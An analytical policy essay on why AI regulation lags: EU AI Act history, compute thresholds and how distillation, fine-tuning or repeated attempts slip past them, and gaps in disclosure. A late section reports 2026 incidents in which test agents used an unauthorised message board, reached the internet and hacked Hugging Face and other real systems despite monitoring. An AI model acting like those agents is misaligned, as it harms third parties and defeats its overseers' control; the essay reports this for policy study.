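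A more basic complaint is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do poorly at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

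Naam finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. This affects the count of doublings, which a constant gap would not. Even if practical ability doubles only half as fast as METR's measure, New York's law would take effect two and a half doublings after a legislator introduced it.

Model development could also speed up further. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found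 most informative.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU's bill

The European Commission published its AI bill on 21 April 2021, ten months after OpenAI released GPT-3. The bill banned a few uses of AI, regulated the high-risk ones strictly and left most others alone, so a model not built for a particular use fit none of its categories.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, proposed largely exempting general-purpose systems. Their makers would have duties only if they marketed a system for a use that the law covered. In May 2022 France, the chair by then, instead proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk products. The Council adopted a version of the French proposal on 6 December 2022 and left the details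 to a later act of the Commission.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position on the AI Act. Governments had already been arguing about such systems for a year, so ChatGPT was only partly a surprise to the EU, but its popularity made the question urgent. The European Parliament went further than the Council. Its position, adopted on 14 June 2023, put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were later used.

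The Council, the Parliament and the Commission then had to agree on one text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers write codes of conduct, without penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. The dispute nearly caused the whole law to fail. On 8 December, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

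The EU formally adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### The digital omnibus

The duties on high-risk uses, the core of the original bill, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The Parliament and the Council adopted the package in June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied. If the omnibus had come into force a week later, companies would briefly have had to comply with rules that lawmakers had already agreed to postpone.

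ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that the omnibus moved the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Protections for job applicants rejected by a hiring program will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, so the rules that negotiators had added late, for the fastest-changing technology, took effect first.

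Although the amendments were partly a retreat, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they also banned some additional AI practices and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The official purpose of the omnibus, according to the British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), was to reduce the regulatory burden and address "acknowledged implementation challenges". One of these was that the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply.

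### Where the time went

Dividing the EU's delay in regulating models into periods, from GPT-3's release to the start of enforcement, shows how much of the delay rapid technological change can explain.

| Part of the delay | Period | Months | Does the speed of AI explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | June 2020 to November 2021 | 17 | Largely |
| Drafting by the Council and the Parliament | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 | Partly |
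| Bargaining between the institutions | June to December 2023 | 6 | Hardly |
| Checking, translation and formal adoption | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 | No |
| Writing the code of practice | August 2024 to July 2025 | 11 | Partly |
| Waiting for enforcement powers | July 2025 to August 2026 | 13 | No |

Officials noticed the problem late because the technology was new and its abilities were hard to foresee. This delay in noticing could recur with each new ability. Governments now rely partly on a few outside testers to spot such abilities, but these testers also struggle to keep up. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited.

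Drafting took longer because ChatGPT was released partway through and the Parliament had to rethink its text. The November dispute, however, was about whether binding rules would hurt European companies, and it could have arisen even if the technology had not been changing quickly.

Half of the time between the Commission's bill and the first enforcement powers came after negotiators had settled on the text, and most of that was a delay lawmakers had written into the law. Developers need some time to prepare their documents, and regulators need to hire staff before they can investigate well. But the EU did not use the time well. A *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews, cited in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), found that the Commission appointed its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, almost two years after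 the law came into force. The Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people.

The US government has spent even less on its own capacity. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the annual budget of the government's AI testing centre at about \$10 million, compared with \$2.1 billion for overseeing medicines at the Food and Drug Administration. Rapid progress in AI makes experts harder to recruit because companies pay them so well, but a legislature can still approve a bigger budget.

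More staff might not be enough. The economist James Broughel argues that agencies also need a reason to produce results. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026), he warns that if officials are given AI tools but their incentives don't change, they may produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions. Adding staff could have the same result. A larger safety unit would shorten the delay only if its managers wanted to open cases.

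The American state laws followed a similar pattern. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. The governor then spent six months negotiating changes before signing it, and it takes effect a year after that. Illinois lawmakers moved a date in their bill from 2027 to 2028 while amending it, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the safety frameworks and audits as the duties that start in 2028. These are the most demanding part of the law, and the postponement gives companies another year before they must comply with them.

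### Is the delay a political choice?

If so much of the delay has little to do with technology, perhaps governments are slow by choice. On this view, governments get the rules they want, and the pacing problem is mostly an excuse for those that don't want to regulate.

Governments have moved fast when they wanted to. China's four months are one example. Italy banned ChatGPT four months after its release, and President Biden signed his executive order after eleven. The US Commerce Department needed no new law to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The omnibus took eight months, compared with more than three years for the Act it amended. This comparison is a little unfair because changing dates is much easier than writing a new law, but the approaching deadline clearly helped, since putting off the decision would have had consequences.

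Governments have also undone rules quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, when it had been in force for less than fifteen months. The technology had changed by then, but the administration revoked the order because it wanted less regulation. If it had been worried about outdated rules, it would have revised the order. In California, the legislature sent SB 1047 to the governor within seven months. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 exactly a year later. Disagreement about the law's content caused the delay, since the legislature had acted fast enough the first time.

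Developers' appeals for rules in autumn 2026 prove little on their own about how far lawmaking lags. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Eleven weeks later there was still no new law. But the Chinese regulator, which needed no vote in a legislature, took longer than that to get from a published draft to rules in force. Congress probably couldn't have passed a law by the end of November even if it had tried as hard as it could.

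Congress has been slow to act even on bills that already exist. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety tests. Parekh reports that it had stalled five months later, along with dozens of others. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a compulsory off switch after the attack on Hugging Face but could not find enough support. The chairman of the responsible House committee said a vote on AI legislation would probably not come until the following year. Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax" and argued that regulation would help China. Congress had draft bills and a reason to hurry, and its leaders could have held hearings in September if they had wanted to.

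The president's opposition is a choice, but a bill can also fail because each party wants a different version or because committee time is short before an election, without anyone having decided that there should be no law. Congress has debated a general privacy law for decades and never passed one, although the problem of companies collecting people's data has been familiar for most of that time. That suggests deadlock would have delayed an AI law even if models had stopped improving in 2023.

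The two explanations also concern different quantities. Politics and procedure mostly determine $T$, the time a law takes, while technology determines $d$, the time models take to double their time horizon. Taking two years to pass a car safety law does modest damage because next year's cars resemble this year's, but in the same two years the time horizon of AI models doubles five or six times. Xue is right that the speed of AI makes delay dangerous, but that speed explains only part of the delay.

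Several developments could show more clearly how much of $T$ is due to choice. The clearest test would be a president and a congressional majority who wanted the same bill. If they passed it within a year, opposition would have been the main obstacle; if they took four years, procedure would explain more of the delay. In Europe, if the Commission tripled its safety unit and then decided cases much sooner, the bottleneck would have been too few staff. If the larger unit were just as slow, that would support Broughel.

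Kornbluh's proposals would also test whether AI develops too fast for regulators. She wants Congress to give an AI agency firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. A default rule penalizes those who would otherwise benefit from delay. If agencies that had always needed more time suddenly finished on schedule, they could have done so before. If they still missed the deadlines, or met them with outdated rules, the technology really would be too fast for them.

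## Why rules written for one generation of models misfit the next

Even a law passed on time can apply to the wrong models. Legislators have to define its scope by some feature that companies can use to determine whether they are covered, and a feature that identifies the most dangerous models when the law passes may not do so two years later. Compute thresholds, which most laws on frontier AI use, are the clearest example.

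### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Risk usually rises gradually, but a law has to divide companies into those with duties and those without. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that any useful threshold is therefore a compromise between what worries lawmakers and what they can measure. Nobody can measure danger directly, but developers can estimate training compute in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that this is useful because officials can act before a dangerous ability appears, whereas testing requires a finished model. The burden on industry is also small because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can manage the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

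The main rules and proposals use one of two figures.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with further duties | In force |
| Biden's executive order | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Public reports on new models, and a safety framework if the developer also earns more than \$500 million | In force |
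| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Testing, risk reports and outside evaluation, if revenue or research spending is also high enough | Proposed |

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Proposals for international agreements vary far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. Those limits range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, so people who want the same kind of treaty evidently disagree about where the danger begins.

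### How an ability slips under a threshold

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program corrects it. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs

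$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is just under the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and be just over. The two models would be almost equally capable, but only the second would face the extra duties.

Every threshold produces such cases, and they matter little if the really dangerous models are far above it. The bigger problem is that developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models from different years. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability needs $C_0$ today, then after $t$ years it needs

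$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{6^t}.$$

An ability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today will need about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two. The compute it needs will drop below the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months. In the 667 days between when New York's law was introduced and when it takes effect, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 26-fold.

These figures may exaggerate how quickly small training runs catch up, because many improvements help large runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$. If the efficiency gain were threefold a year instead of sixfold, the ability would still need $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP after two years, just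 above the EU's threshold. The threshold would then remain useful for about ten months longer than at the sixfold rate.

### Too many models and too few

Growing training budgets push unremarkable models over a fixed compute threshold, even as efficiency gains let capable ones stay under it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

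Raising a compute threshold would keep it in line with the largest training runs but let more models with a given dangerous ability fall below it. Suppose the threshold starts at $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, the threshold should rise to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ after two years to keep pace. But if regulators want to keep catching one particular ability, such as detailed help with making a virus more contagious, it should fall to $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ over the same period. These two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 600.

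Whether a law should follow the frontier depends on what the law is for. New dangers will probably appear first in the most capable models, so a law meant to find them should follow the frontier. The EU's Act mostly does this, since it defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models. A known danger remains after the frontier has moved on, so a law meant to prevent it should still cover models that have fallen behind. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but they left that problem to future legislation.

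### Anthropic's figures

That future may be close. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold may also be too high.

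The total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards successful answers. California also counts later training along with the original run, so a Claude model below $10^{26}$ falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, and Anthropic has no duty under that law to publish a report when it releases one. Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because only "most" of its models are below the threshold and larger ones such as Mythos may be above it. But the law would not cover a rival that kept all its models below the threshold, even if the rival earned billions of dollars and its models were as capable as the best Claude models.

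The EU's threshold is lower, so it could still cover such models over a wide range of training compute. For example, a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would be below California's threshold but at five times the EU's. Kaplan did not give a compute figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how many fall between the two thresholds.

The disclosure also worried people who want governments to slow AI down by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements of this kind, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models took more than $10^{26}$. If he is right, the threshold would still cover the very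 best models of 2026, but not for long at a sixfold annual gain.

### Abilities that training compute misses

Even an exact figure for training compute can be a poor measure of what people can do with a model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if training the stronger model took a hundred times as much. The smaller model will usually be weaker, but it may keep the ability that worried lawmakers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check whether a company has used distillation to get around a threshold.

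Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, can take even less. Fine-tuning the model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens needs $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of its original training. At the speed assumed earlier, a single chip could do it in about 17 days. That may be enough to strip a downloaded model of its safeguards. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered fine-tuned models, but it set a minimum cost of \$10 million and left a state agency to choose a compute threshold. It would have applied to a company building a major new model on top of an old one, but not to someone removing safeguards cheaply. One of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban later training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, still more than 150 times what this example needs.

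People can also get more out of a model without training it at all. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that letting agents use more compute while they work changes their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

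$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Real attempts share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, but a hacker can easily see which attempt worked and discard the rest. Running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token. If each attempt uses a million tokens, 50 attempts with the same 100-billion-parameter model take $10^{19}$ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime imposes a duty based on this kind of compute.

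A threshold on the compute used to run a model would be hard to design, since a hospital reading a million scans might need more than a hacker. Limiting what agents can access is probably better. Developers now connect models to tools, let them run programs and have many copies work together, as in the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. The damage such a group can do depends heavily on the passwords it has, its internet access and the number of copies, none of which affects training compute.

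### Models that stay inside the company

Many duties under the EU's rules begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and some models never reach that point. *Beyond Training* identifies the Act's exceptions for internal use as a further weakness of its threshold. One recital excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that attacks another company's computers presumably no longer qualifies, but the exception may have applied until the model got out.

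California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests. But this duty has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations as the rest of the law, so a company could use a smaller, more efficient model to write most of its research code and have nothing to report.

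In June, Anthropic proposed that covered developers' six-monthly risk reports include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. This would close part of the gap, but a developer could use such a model for months before the next report was due. Requiring developers to report the model when they start using it internally, as Amodei suggested in November, would fit the danger better.

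The attack on Hugging Face has increased support for wider rules in California. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of the law it had once opposed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and set baseline standards for all AI companies. Universal standards would prevent models from escaping regulation by falling below a threshold, but would bring back the fixed costs that ruin small firms unless the basic duties were very light. Widening the law's scope does not solve the separate problem of what officials can find out about a company's internal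 models.

### What else could trigger a duty

Several other triggers could replace training compute or supplement it.

| Trigger | How a developer could evade it | How it ages | What officials need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distil a stronger model, or understate the total | Within a year or two | Reliable records of training |
| Revenue or research spending | Divide the business among several companies | Slowly | Audited accounts |
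| Measured abilities | Test the model badly, or train it to do badly on the test | Slowly for a well-defined danger, though the tests wear out quickly | Access to the model and good tests |
| Designation by a regulator | Lobby the regulator or sue | Hardly at all, if the regulator keeps watching | Wide knowledge of models and their uses |
| A threshold that an agency can amend | Lobby against each change | As fast as the agency falls behind | Evidence for each new figure |

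Money is the easiest of these measures to check. A company may dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI, but accountants have long experience with such questions. Like Anthropic's size limits, though, a revenue threshold can miss a small company that trains a dangerous model. Legislators widened this gap when they raised SB 53's revenue threshold from \$100 million to \$500 million. Research spending is a better guide for a company that has no product yet. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists both revenue and research spending, along with a company's valuation, the capital it has raised and its number of AI staff. Using several measures makes evasion harder, but all of these will miss a small team that starts from a powerful downloaded model.

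Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposal for a California commission that would define its own capability threshold and apply it to sufficiently large companies. Defining that threshold would be hard. Ho and colleagues note that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AISI's results show that measured capability also depends on how much compute the tester lets the model use. And because a model can't be tested until it has been trained, a capability threshold is little help in deciding whether training should go ahead.

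OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which is closely related to the perplexity score that Altman and Brockman favour. Developers measure this loss after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on loss alone would have treated them the same. Kaplan warns that such a limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

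Officials would also struggle to compare companies by loss, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on different data. Changes in loss are hard to interpret too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years, but Radar Digital reports that indicators of ability did not accelerate as much.

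A regulator who can designate individual models does not need one formula for all of them. The European Commission can already classify a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify this. Designation is the best answer to distillation, since officials can judge the smaller model by what it does, however little compute its developer used to make it. But officials have to know that the model exists, and an understaffed office might designate only models that have been in the news. A company will also want reasons it can challenge in court.

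Letting an agency amend the threshold is less ambitious and easier to combine with the other triggers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold and add new benchmarks without putting a new law through the Parliament. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" as the technology changed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis reports that legislators removed this power to satisfy the bill's opponents and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Changing the threshold now takes another statute, and the compute needed for a given ability may fall sixfold before the next legislative session ends.

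### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they were never meant to measure danger precisely. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended that regulators update them and add other measures as the technology and the market changed. Even *Beyond Training*, which criticises the thresholds for not accounting for how people use models, considers them a useful way to identify models that may be highly capable.

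A compute threshold can catch many harmless models without imposing much expense if the next step is cheap. Suppose 100 models a year exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP, a full audit costs \$5 million and a short test for dangerous abilities costs \$200,000. Auditing every model would cost \$500 million. Testing all of them and auditing only the ten most worrying would cost \$70 million, and most developers above the threshold would pay only for the short test. The same reasoning supports beginning with light duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

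Cheap tests don't help if a dangerous model falls below the training threshold and is never tested. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a training run across many small clusters, and efficiency gains erode the second. Kaplan's figures make it reckless to assume that models below $10^{26}$ FLOP are safe, though they do not prove that such models are catastrophically dangerous. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP with a yearly review would be safer, provided the regulator could also designate models below it.

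## What regulators do not know about the models they oversee

Officials cannot designate a dangerous model if they do not know it exists. An OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI used it only for research, never planned to release it, and first mentioned it in public after the attack. Officials also know little about many models already on sale. The table sorts the missing information into layers.

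| Information | Who has it | Who lacks it | Decision that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and compute | The developer | Officials, customers, authors whose work is in the data | Whether a model exceeds a threshold, and how far to trust its test scores |
| Abilities and test results | The developer, in part | Officials and customers; nobody has a full list | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards |
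| Models used only inside the company | The developer, and sometimes an evaluator under contract | Officials and the public | Whether to restrict a model before its release |
| Incidents | The developer, the victim or neither | Officials, until somebody tells them | Whether to stop a test, warn other victims or change the law |
| Effects after release | Developers and deployers, each in part | Officials; for downloaded copies, the developer too | Which uses need rules |

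The hiring tool shows why nobody sees the whole last layer. The model's developer may have a record of every CV processed on its computers, but it has none if the toolmaker runs a downloaded copy of the model. It also doesn't learn which rejected applicants would have done the job well. The employer knows only how the people it hired performed. A labour regulator deciding whether such tools need a special rule has neither the CV records nor the employer's information unless someone shares them.

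### What developers publish

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores companies on 100 indicators and explains what a company has to disclose to satisfy each one. Of these, 34 concern how the company built its flagship model, including the data, compute, energy and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, such as its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and whether the company reports misuse.

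In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies each for a report on its flagship model, and seven submitted one. They wrote reports on six more companies from public information, scored all 13 and let the companies clarify their disclosures.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, more than two-thirds of its 2024 score. Meta lost 29 points, about half of its score, and OpenAI lost 14.

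These averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and those four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The rise in 2024 also partly reflected a change of method, since the researchers had begun asking companies for reports, which prompted the companies to disclose information they had never published before.

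Better evidence suggests that companies did become less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Some also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

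No 2026 edition had appeared by early December, and the journal version by Wan and colleagues (2026) is the same study. Stanford CRFM lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models scored, and both companies have since released much stronger models. The scores also predate California's SB 53, so they may understate what some developers publish now.

In 2025 companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Anyone can download the main models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, but all three companies scored in the bottom half. Outsiders can test a model they have downloaded, but the download does not show them what its developer trained it on.

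Secrecy about training data also makes test results harder to trust. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 30 of which were in the training data, and the model remembers the answers to all 30. If it can solve half of the rest, it will score 65, although it would score about 50 on questions it had not seen. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

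The index measures only what companies make public, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. A regulator with the power to demand documents could know much more than the public does, but American officials in 2026 mostly had to rely on what companies chose to announce about incidents.

### Who noticed when test agents got out

OpenAI missed several signs before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that when the agents' activity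 caused an outage in early July, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* points out. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, so the company learned that its own test had caused the attack four days after the attack became public. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

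Other developers then searched their records. Meta reported that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

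| Who ran the test | When the agents acted | Who noticed first | When the tester knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, in a search of old records | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | August | 9 September |
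| UK AI Security Institute | By 28 July | The institute's own security team | 28 July | 4 August |

The British institute, AISI, noticed fastest. It reports that its security team saw unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A government body learned what had happened without waiting for a company to announce it, but only because it was running the test itself. The incident also shows that government testers can lose control of an agent.

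There may be incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, so the company widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training. According to Anthropic, the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic, although the company searched its own records with the help of its own model. The result provides no evidence about developers that have not looked.

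Officials generally learned about the incident the same way everyone else did. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that the president's technology adviser received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure. Representative Casar's office worked out from the two companies' announcements that the intrusion had begun days before OpenAI knew about it. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government what reporting requirements existed for such incidents.

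Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents and that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. California has a confidential channel for reporting critical incidents, run by Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that companies may first have trade secrets removed. The state will publish its first summary in 2027.

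The outside investigation of OpenAI also had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warning signs in May and June, so the public depends on OpenAI's own 37-page report for information about them. The report is quite candid and includes several facts that embarrass the company, but the office of Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for, and Senator Josh Hawley accused it of withholding important details, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

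### Secrets and unread records

Some of this information is missing because developers withhold it, most often for competitive reasons. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

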